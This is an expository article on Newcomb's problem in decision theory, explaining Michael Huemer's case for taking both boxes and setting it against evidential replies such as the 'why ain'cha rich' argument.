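# Michael Huemer's verdict on Newcomb's problem in Paradox Lost

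## The two boxes and the two rules of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses among options. You may take one box or two. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and filled the boxes accordingly, so that two well-established rules of rational choice seem to give opposite answers. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years.

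In *Paradox Lost*, Michael Huemer (2018) treats Newcomb's problem as one of four paradoxes of rational choice, alongside the self-torturer, the surprise quiz and the two envelopes. He aims to solve ten philosophical puzzles in the book while keeping classical logic and decision theory intact. His publisher describes Newcomb's problem as a case where we seem to maximize our expected profit by taking an unknown sum of money when we could have had the same sum plus $1,000. Huemer would take both boxes, and he holds that expected utility, correctly interpreted, supports that choice.

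### The set-up

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, heard of it from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969 in his essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The now-standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also uses, goes like this.

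You face two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Some time ago, the predictor forecast your choice, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing or left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. You know all of this, and you know the predictor is seldom wrong.

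| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor cannot change the contents afterwards. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is a demon who scanned your brain last night, and her only unusual power is forecasting.

In Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but you knew that the first held $1,000, so the difference does not affect the problem. Nozick put no figure on the predictor's accuracy and said only that you have enormous confidence in its predictions. He also specified that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it foresees that a player will toss a coin to try to defeat the forecast.

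### Dominance and its condition

In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be that affects how your act turns out. The table's two columns are the states here. Dominance is the rule that you should choose an act that does better than its rival in every state.

If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, and this comparison doesn't require knowing how likely either case is.

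Many *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem took this argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Martin Gardner gave Nozick the magazine's mathematical column for March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and Nozick thought that diagnosis too simple. Someone who two-boxes on grounds of dominance expects to get only $1,000, but reasons that, with the opaque box empty, one-boxing would have left them with nothing.

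Dominance needs a restriction, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns values to the same case. Passing is worth 5 to her if she had fun instead of studying, and 1 if she studied. Failing is worth −2 if she had fun and −8 if she studied. Not studying is therefore better by 4 points if she passes and by 6 if she fails.

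The reasoning is plainly bad, because studying affects whether she passes. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Comparing the options within each column ignores the main effect of studying, which is to make passing much more likely.

So the rule applies only when the states are independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean two things here, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which of them the rule requires. A state is probabilistically independent of your act if its probability is the same whichever act you suppose yourself to perform. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's states are independent in neither sense, so her mistake doesn't show which sense matters. The states in Newcomb's table are causally independent of your act but not probabilistically independent, because taking only the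 opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside but doesn't cause it to be there.

In the 1969 essay, Nozick formulated a rule that allowed the use of dominance only where the probabilities of the states did not vary with the act, and otherwise required calculating expected utility. He then rejected the rule because of cases like this one, which he repeated in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will die of it too. The gene responsible also brings a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball. Nozick asks whether he should play baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father.

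Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career changes how likely he should think it is that S was his father, but who his father was was settled before he was born. Under Nozick's first rule dominance would not apply, yet it seems to give the right answer, which is that he should take the career he prefers. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether the act influences the state, not on whether it changes our estimate of the state.

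Nozick cautioned that a clear case resembling a hard one doesn't settle the hard one, since whatever makes the second case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who draws the parallel has to explain why the hard case is less clear without giving a reason to decide it differently. Nozick attempted such an explanation for Newcomb's problem and kept the dominance principle there. One-boxers who liken the problem to a game in which you move first and in the open need to give such an explanation too.

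Some two-boxers also object to the causal version of the rule. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* offers counterexamples to it and argues for two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. Philosophers therefore dispute which general rule justifies taking both boxes, even though the table clearly shows that doing so yields $1,000 more in either case.

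### The evidential calculation

Expected utility is the value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability and added up. Utility is a measure of how much you value an outcome. For an act A and two states, S₁ and S₂:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂)

The formula doesn't specify what "the probability of S₁ if A" means. One ready interpretation from probability theory is the conditional probability P(S₁ | A), which equals P(S₁ and A) divided by P(A) and measures how probable the state is given that you perform the act. With these probabilities as weights, the formula gives the act's evidential expected utility, and evidential decision theory is the view that you should maximize it.

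By this method, the student should study after all. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She can keep her original columns, because the weights now reflect how likely each outcome is given her choice, which the dominance rule leaves out.

For Newcomb's problem, suppose with Schmidtz and Wright that the predictor is right 90% of the time, and let utility equal dollars:

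One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is worth $799,000 more. It would still be worth more with a much less accurate predictor. Let *a* be the probability that the million is in the opaque box given that you one-box, and *b* the probability that it is there given that you two-box. One-boxing is worth *a* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *b* × $1,000,000 plus the guaranteed $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001. If the predictor has the same probability *p* of being right about either choice, then *a* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p*, and the condition becomes 2*p* − 1 > 0.001, or *p* > 0.5005.

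The two acts therefore have the same expected value, $500,500, when the predictor is 50.05% accurate. At any higher accuracy, even one barely better than chance, the evidential calculation favors taking one box.

Many correspondents in Gardner's column calculated this cutoff and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that it is correct only if the value of money is proportional to its amount. For someone whose utility instead rises with the square root of the sum, so that a million dollars is worth about 32 times as much as a thousand, the cutoff moves only to about 50.8%.

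The phrase "right 90% of the time" involves a more troublesome assumption. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing that a natural reading concerns people who received a given forecast, so that, for example, 90% of those forecast to one-box did so. The calculation instead requires that 90% of those who one-boxed had been forecast to do so. These percentages can differ a lot. Suppose the predictor forecasts that 10 people in a hundred will one-box and 90 will two-box, and nine tenths of each group act as forecast. Then 18 people one-box, 9 from each group, and only half of them find the million. One-boxing still wins the evidential calculation, but its expected value is $500,000 rather than $900,000. Most writers on the problem stipulate the reading that the calculation requires.

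### Where the rules collide

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each state, and your act doesn't affect which state obtains, so dominance with a causal condition favours two-boxing. Given the predictor's record, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility, so the rule of maximizing it favours one-boxing. The two rules appear to conflict, since you cannot follow both.

The conflict depends on pairing those two versions of the rules. An evidential decision theorist can say that dominance does not apply, because the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts. A causal decision theorist, who weights each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about, can accept dominance here and say that the evidential calculation used the wrong probabilities. Both positions are consistent. Huemer likewise keeps both dominance and expected utility in this case, by claiming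 that the correct interpretation of expected utility rules out the calculation that gave $900,000 and $101,000.

Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither act dominates. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, the new states are probabilistically independent of the acts, so an evidential decision theorist can accept this table. But the states are not causally independent of the acts, because the prediction has already been made and whether it is right depends on what you now do. Each table passes one test of independence and fails the other, so neither is neutral, and choosing between them raises the original disagreement again.

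### How people answer

Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report on a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them answered the question on Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

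Specialists lean much more heavily towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The group is small, and its strong preference could come from expertise or from shared training.

Outside philosophy, one-boxers have usually outnumbered two-boxers. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, and most of the rest said the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent. Small experiments in 1979 and 1992 also found majorities for one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a one-box majority in its first study and a two-box majority in its second, which did more to rule out the idea that a present choice can affect a past forecast. The researchers suggest that this control explains the difference. If they are right,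 some one-boxers in earlier polls chose as they did because they thought, or half thought, that their choice would help to put the money in the box, not because they endorsed evidential expected utility. A causal decision theorist who made that assumption would also take one box.

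## Huemer's case for taking both boxes

Huemer takes both boxes, and he does not think this requires giving up expected utility. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post arguing that nobody can rationally believe they face the problem, reports that Huemer defends this view against Nozick, who presented expected utility as favouring one box.

Yost and Mebius present a causal calculation of this kind in *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a video for the YouTube science channel Veritasium. They say in the video's description that they based it on a post by Huemer. The wording is theirs, so only the verdict and the core of the arithmetic come from Huemer. The division into premises below is a reconstruction.

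### One probability for both acts

1. You should choose the act with the greatest expected utility.
2. In working out an act's expected utility, you should weight each outcome by how probable it is that the act would bring it about.
3. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change its contents.
4. So the same probability, *q*, that the million is in the box applies to both acts.

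With utility equal to dollars, the two acts come out as follows:

One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = $1,000,000*q*

Two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *q* is. An evidential decision theorist can agree that you should maximize expected utility and that you can't control what is in the boxes, but disagrees about which probabilities to use in weighting the outcomes.

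| Probability of the million | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| *q* = 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The evidential calculation compares $900,000 with $101,000, which are in different rows of this table. The evidential theorist values one-boxing as if the million were 90% likely to be there and two-boxing as if it were 10% likely. On Huemer's view, you have to compare the two options within a single row, because your choice can't change which row you are in, even if you don't know which one it is.

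Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, and let *t* be your probability that you will one-box. Then *q* = 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*), or 0.1 + 0.8*t*. So *q* is 0.1 if you are sure you will take both boxes, 0.5 if you are evenly undecided, and 0.9 if you are sure you will take one. Your estimate of what is in the box may therefore change as you deliberate, but at every value of *q* the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

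Yost and Mebius define their probability a little differently, as the probability, just before the computer made its prediction, that it would predict one-boxing. That definition helps to show why your present choice can't affect the number, but it isn't quite the one that causal decision theorists normally use. If a trustworthy friend looked inside the opaque box and told you it was empty, the earlier probability wouldn't change, but your present confidence that the box contains the million would fall to nearly zero. You should use your present confidence to estimate your winnings. The comparison between the acts is the same under either definition, because any number that is the same for both acts cancels out.

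For the same reason, the argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. One of the presenters remarks that it makes no difference whether the predictor is 90% or 100% reliable. The argument also doesn't require utility to be proportional to money. If utility rises with the square root of the sum, two-boxing is better by about 28.5 units at *q* = 0.1 and by about 3.6 at *q* = 0.9. The advantage is smaller when you probably have a million already, but it stays positive as long as you prefer more money to less.

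This also explains why dominance and expected utility now agree. When the weights are the same for both acts, the act with the larger payoff in every column must have the larger weighted sum, so dominance gives the same answer without the calculation.

The causal calculation doesn't always favour two-boxing. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box every time but has fitted a trapdoor that removes it, nine times in ten, if you reach for both boxes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The evidential calculation gives the same figure for two-boxing in the original problem, but here reaching for both boxes would cause you to lose the money. The two-boxing presenter in the video would also switch to one box if the computer made its prediction by looking through a wormhole into the future, if the game were repeated so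 that each choice built up a reputation, or if players could commit themselves before the prediction. In all of these variants, your act or your promise influences the contents, which the original problem rules out.

### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The classic statement of this way of calculating is Allan Gibbard and William Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978). They started from a difference between two kinds of "if". "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, given that somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was waiting. Sentences of the second kind are called counterfactual, or subjunctive, conditionals. In the usual notation, given in morallawwithin's *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, A □→ *x* means that *x* would result if you chose A.

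Gibbard and Harper's causal expected utility weights each outcome by the probability of such a conditional:

U(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × D(O₁) + P(A □→ O₂) × D(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and D is how desirable each one is. The evidential formula, which Dorst also sets out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, has P(O₁ | A) where this one has P(A □→ O₁). More generally, according to Fusco (2023), each theory adjusts your present probabilities on the supposition that you choose A, and the theories differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

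In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if you one-boxed, you would get $1,000,000" is true if and only if the million is already in the box, so its probability is *q*. The conditional "if you two-boxed, you would get $1,001,000" is true in the same circumstances, so its probability is also *q*. With the remaining outcomes included, the formula gives $1,000,000*q* for one-boxing and $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 for two-boxing. Huemer's arithmetic in this case is the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

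Their formula gives the same answer however you draw the table, an advantage that isn't visible in the shorter calculation. Suppose the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the division that seemed to remove dominance. If you were to one-box, the predictor would be right if and only if it had forecast one-boxing, which has probability *q*. If you were to two-box, it would be right with probability 1 − *q*. One-boxing is again worth $1,000,000*q*, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000 + *q* × $1,001,000 = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, as before.

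The formula also works for the student deciding whether to study. Studying would cause her chance of passing to rise from 20% to 90%, so the causal weights match the evidential ones and she should study. The two theories differ only where an act is evidence for something it doesn't help cause.

Huemer's position differs from Gibbard and Harper's mainly in how he describes the result. They distinguished two kinds of expected utility, and took the evidential kind to measure how welcome it would be to learn that you were about to perform the act. Huemer speaks of one correct interpretation. The difference is minor, because Gibbard and Harper also thought that only the causal kind should guide choice.

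The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a drawback of calling this the correct interpretation. An act's evidential expected utility is how desirable it is, all things considered, that you perform the act. A causal decision theorist therefore has to say that a rational person sometimes picks an act although a more desirable one was available. In Newcomb's problem, you would be happier to learn that you were going to one-box, but on Huemer's view you should still two-box. According to the textbook, the evidential account is more plausible on the face of it.

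A two-boxer can answer that we already distinguish good news from reasons to act in other cases. The man in Nozick's example, who may carry a fatal gene, would be glad to find himself drawn to baseball, but this gives him no reason to take it up. If that is the right response to his case, good news about yourself is a poor guide to action whenever the act doesn't produce the good thing it indicates. The case would then support weighting outcomes by what the act would bring about, which is the premise Huemer most needs.

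### Would the prediction have been different?

Gibbard and Harper's formula favours two boxes only if its conditionals are understood in a certain way. Suppose you think that if you were to one-box, the predictor would have forecast it and the million would be there, and that if you were to two-box, the box would be empty. If each of those conditionals has a probability of 0.9, the formula gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. A one-boxer who understands the conditionals this way could therefore accept the causal formula unchanged.

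Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend conditionals of this sort. They hold that a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions cohere over time, and that rational decisions have to be made against that background. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through comes too late to move the ball, but a golfer who planned to stop at impact would swing badly. Your choice likewise comes too late to affect the boxes, but your psychological make-up causes both the choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the opaque box. Viger and colleagues argue that if you had chosen differently, your make-up would have been different beforehand, and so would the prediction. They conclude that you should one-box.

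A conditional like this, which runs from a later event to an earlier one, is called a backtracking counterfactual. The usual reply comes from David Lewis's paper "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). As thiagovscoelho recounts, Lewis thought that counterfactuals are vague, and that we resolve the vagueness in a standard way in most contexts and in a backtracking way in special ones. On the standard reading, if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. We would say that nobody would have struck the match if it hadn't lit only in a special context.

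One of Lewis's own examples closely fits Viger and colleagues' argument. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. We can follow this second line of thought, which relies on the coherence of Jim's character. But it would be terrible advice to tell Jim to ask for help on that basis, because the quarrel happened and asking won't undo it.

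On the standard reading, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the choice and then imagine making the other choice. The contents of the opaque box stay the same in both cases, so Huemer can use a single *q* for both.

Lewis's account shows that the two-boxer is using counterfactuals in their ordinary sense, but not that this sense is the right one for decisions, because Lewis himself allowed that some contexts call for the other, backtracking sense. *Two-boxing is irrational* raises an objection here. A two-boxer has to deny that if you were to perform the act you don't in fact perform, the predictor would have forecast it, even when the predictor is never in fact wrong. The paper calls this denial dubious as a claim about English conditionals, since we can often give backward-looking counterfactuals a backtracking reading.

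I think a two-boxer can concede the point about English.

The premise about weights can be stated without counterfactuals. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where you take it and every fact your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. Kment offers this as a new account, also meant to handle some cases that count against standard causal decision theory, but like Huemer's argument, it holds the contents of the box fixed. A one-boxer then has to dispute whether a decision-maker should hold those facts fixed, and the meaning of "would" no longer matters.

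Terence Horgan, a philosopher who one-boxes, disputes it. According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan first argued that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts that call for backtracking. He later dropped counterfactuals and relied on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which doesn't rest on any evidence about which act you will perform. You know in this way that the predictor will very probably be right. Horgan infers that you may disregard the outcomes in which it is wrong, which leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

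Horgan also states the dispute in terms of power, for the case where you are certain that the predictor is right. The two-boxer holds the contents of the boxes fixed and reasons that if the million is there, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing, so taking both is better either way. The one-boxer holds the predictor's success fixed and reasons that you lack the power to falsify the prediction, so the only outcomes in your power are $1,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one. Horgan could not show that rationality requires holding the predictor's success fixed, and he ended by calling the problem a deep antinomy of practical reason.

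thiagovscoelho objects that act-independent knowledge of this kind is impossible, because you could know that your act will match the prediction only by knowing both the prediction and the act, or by knowing of some mechanism that links them. This seems too strict. Someone who has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times has good inductive grounds for expecting another success, without any idea of which choice is coming. A better reply for Huemer is to grant the knowledge and deny that it bears on the choice. You can be confident that the prediction will turn out to match your act and still recognize that, if the million is there, taking both boxes would get you the million and the $1,000.

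### If causal dominance is false

Spencer and Wells agree with Huemer that you should take both boxes, but they reject the causal dominance principle. Huemer argues from expected utility instead, but this doesn't let him avoid their criticism. If one act does better than another in every state, and neither act influences the states, the better act always has the higher causal expected utility. So anyone who says that you should always maximize causal expected utility is committed to the causal dominance principle too, and a counterexample to the principle would also be a counterexample to the general rule in Huemer's argument.

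Decision theorists have discussed hostile predictors as a challenge to the principle. Suppose, for example, that a predictor has put $100 in one of two closed boxes, the one it expects you to leave shut. It is right 90% of the time about people who open a box for free. For $5, you can join a group whose choices it predicts no better than chance.

| | $100 in the left box | $100 in the right box |
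|---|---|---|
| Open left for free | $100 | $0 |
| Pay, then open left | $95 | −$5 |
| Open right for free | $0 | $100 |
| Pay, then open right | −$5 | $95 |

In both columns, you end up with $5 more if you open the left box for free than if you pay and open it, and the same is true of the right box. Causal dominance therefore rules out paying, and so does the causal calculation, whatever probability you give to each column. But people who pay end up with $45 on average, compared with $10 for people who don't pay. Many will feel that paying is at least reasonable.

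A causal decision theorist can insist that the fee is wasted, since anyone who paid it would have been $5 better off opening the same box for free. Two-boxers say the same about one-boxers. But in Newcomb's problem you know which option would pay the most, whereas with the hostile predictor you never do. As soon as you settle on opening a box for free, you have reason to think the money is in the other one.

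This difference helps to explain how someone could give up causal dominance and still take both boxes. Spencer and Wells argue instead from guidance and actual value, without using any value of *q*. On a natural reading, an act's actual value is what it would get you given how things really stand. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the greater actual value whether the opaque box is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 against nothing). So you know which act gets you more, even though you don't know how much you will get, and you can let that knowledge guide you.

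With only two options, an act that does better in every state is also the one you know has the greatest actual value, so the two principles give the same result. They can give different results when there are more options, as in the table above, where opening left for free beats paying to open left but may still be much worse than opening right. Huemer could therefore adopt the argument from actual value for Newcomb's problem and keep his verdict, though he would no longer be basing it on expected utility. This would not help him against Viger and colleagues, because an act's actual value still depends on what you would get by performing it, and on a backtracking reading you would get $1,000 by taking both boxes.

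## The evidential reply that one-boxers end up richer

Huemer applies a single probability to both acts, so your choice doesn't affect how confident you should be that the million is there. An evidential decision theorist thinks this ignores good evidence. You know that most people who take one box find the million and most who take both do not, and your own choice will put you in one of those groups. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, sums up the evidential view as the claim that a rational person does whatever they regard as the best evidence that they will get what they want. A million dollars is worth the same to you whether or not you caused it to be in the box, so an evidentialist will say that you should judge an act by everything it indicates about the outcome, not only by what it causes.

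### The argument from riches

According to Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had taken to taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this challenge the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version of it in steps, roughly as follows:

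1. In Newcomb's problem, people who one-box get more on average than people who two-box.
2. Everyone can see in advance that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So causal decision theory recommends an act that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, the same figures as in the evidential calculation.

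Two-boxers accept the first premise, because it follows from the description of the problem, but they dispute the inference from doing better on average to choosing rationally. Wells points out that one way of drawing this inference begs the question, because it assumes evidential decision theory, on which a rational act is one with the greatest expected return, calculated using probabilities conditional on the act. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, where one-boxers end up richer because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

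Ahmed thinks the greater wealth of one-boxers puts the burden of proof on causal theorists. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), in a passage Schwarz quotes in *Why ain'cha rich?*, he complains that they merely have an intuition that it matters what would have happened if you had acted otherwise, and that they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better. Ahmed also discusses a higher-stakes example from William MacAskill, in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed would leave the gum, and thinks it reasonable to blame a two-boxer for betting other people's lives on outwitting the predictor.

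In *Newcomb University*, Elga (2020) presents the challenge as a short play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, shows a potential donor around a building and keeps putting a finger into the electrical outlets, getting a painful shock each time. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether that person will touch it, and irrevocably selects a program.

| | Outlet forecast a touch | Outlet forecast no touch |
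|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Leave it alone | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Causey touches the outlet because the program is already running and touching is better in both columns. But the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. The cats and the first-year students leave the outlets alone and go unharmed, while Causey, the expert on avoiding shocks, is shocked repeatedly. Huemer's method supports Causey's choice, since touching comes out ahead whatever probability you assign to the first column.

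### Unequal opportunities

The standard causal reply, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, is that one-boxers had more money in front of them. Wells develops this reply with a variant of the problem. An observer looked at you yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if they judged that you have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to one-box and green-eyed people tend to two-box. The one-boxers will be much richer, but nobody should conclude that they chose well. They are rich because the observer favours blue eyes, and each of them gained nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

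Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains for some property. People who have it tend to one-box, people who lack it tend to two-box, and the predictor gives the million to those who have it. Comparing the two groups' wealth is then unfair for the same reason. Most one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000.

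In this reply, Wells concedes that one-boxers predictably end up richer and that a two-boxer has reason to envy them for the predictor's favour, though not for their decisions. He also accepts that wealth is a sign of rationality when people have had equal opportunities.

An evidentialist can object that you know the colour of your eyes but not what the scan found. In the blue-eyes case, your choice gives you no new evidence about the money, so evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing there. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection edited by Ahmed, describes an account of opportunity that Ahmed bases on this difference. On this account, an outcome is open to you if your confidence in it depends on what you currently intend to do. Everyone who faces a reliable but fallible predictor then has the same opportunities, and the one-boxers do better with them. Spencer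 objects that you could improve people's opportunities in this sense by deluding them. For example, you could give poor people who had no real chance of becoming rich the "opportunity" to do so by convincing them that hard work would make them rich.

Ahmed's 2019 paper makes a different objection to the reply, using an example from the free will debate. Black, a neurosurgeon, has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a sign that always precedes a decision to vote for McCain. If the sign appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, although Black never interfered.

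Suppose Jones is choosing between two buttons, one that pays $1,000 and one that pays nothing. If the chip detects the sign that he is about to press the second, Black arranges for him to receive $1 million whichever he presses. This is a Newcomb problem. Jones is able to press the second button, and Black has ruled out his pressing it without getting the million, just as Black ruled out a vote for McCain. Ahmed infers that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, and can't complain that he lacked one if he ends up with $1,000.

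A two-boxer can reply that Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, since the chip had not detected the sign and he would have succeeded if he had tried. Ahmed accepts that this reply is consistent, so his argument doesn't refute the appeal to unequal opportunities. But anyone who makes that appeal must accept a disputed view about Black and Jones.

### Having wealth and creating it

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a reply that doesn't depend on equalizing people's opportunities. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. After several failed attempts, Chloe decides that rationality should be measured by how much money people's choices add, rather than by how much money they have. The amount a choice adds is the difference between what you got and what the other option would have got you.

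If Chloe and Erica play many times with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Chloe will have an average of $101,000 available and will take all of it. Erica will have an average of $901,000 available and will leave $1,000 behind each time. So Chloe's choices gain her $1,000 per game and Erica's lose her $1,000, although Erica ends up far richer. Chloe compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. She also imagines that the predictor pays the million into your bank account the day before you choose, so you only have to decide whether to take the $1,000. Refusing it would plainly add nothing to your account.

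Chloe has to concede that rational people can predictably end up poorer, and not only in Newcomb's problem. In another of their games, one envelope holds $20. A second holds $100 if the predictor forecast that you would take the first, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is again right 90% of the time. Taking the second envelope yields $10 on average, $10 less than the first would have given you. Taking the first yields $20, but the second would have given you $90 on average, so you forgo $70. Chloe's rule is to forgo as little as possible, so she takes the second envelope and on average makes half as much as Erica. Many people will find this harder to accept than two-boxing, because here Erica's option guarantees her more than Chloe can expect.

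Erica is not persuaded. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 doesn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks that her choice being evidence of the million is enough for her to take credit for it. Chloe says she has a hard time understanding this, and they part without agreeing.

### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

Wells also tries to turn the argument against evidentialists, with a case where they do worse even though everyone has an equal opportunity. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. You should take it for free, which gains you $1,000 on average.

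Next, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box or take it for free, and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects you to pay. In the other two cases, a coin toss decides. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidentialist sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would show that the predictor forecast it and so that the cheque is certainly inside, for a gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an expected gain of about $2,667. So she pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an expected loss of about $3,667, so she pays again. Before looking, however,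 she would much rather take the box for free. She knows she will pay if she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which this result holds. As Weatherson explains, Ahmed objects that the two people have different evidence at the first stage, because each knows which theory they will follow at the second. Weatherson thinks this would also defeat the original argument, since one-boxers and two-boxers likewise differ in what they expect to find in the opaque box.

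Weatherson adds a case that avoids the complaint. You see how a coin lands and announce "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted your strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. An evidentialist's announcements reveal the answer, and she averages 42 units. Someone who follows Gallow's rule always says "up", which gives the demon no information about the coin, and averages 127. But this result depends on one payoff of 400 that is available only when the coin lands heads, where both theories give the same advice. If you reduce that payoff to anything between 0 and 60, the evidentialist averages more. Weatherson concludes only that defenders of evidential decision theory can't consistently rely on the argument from riches, not that the theory is false.

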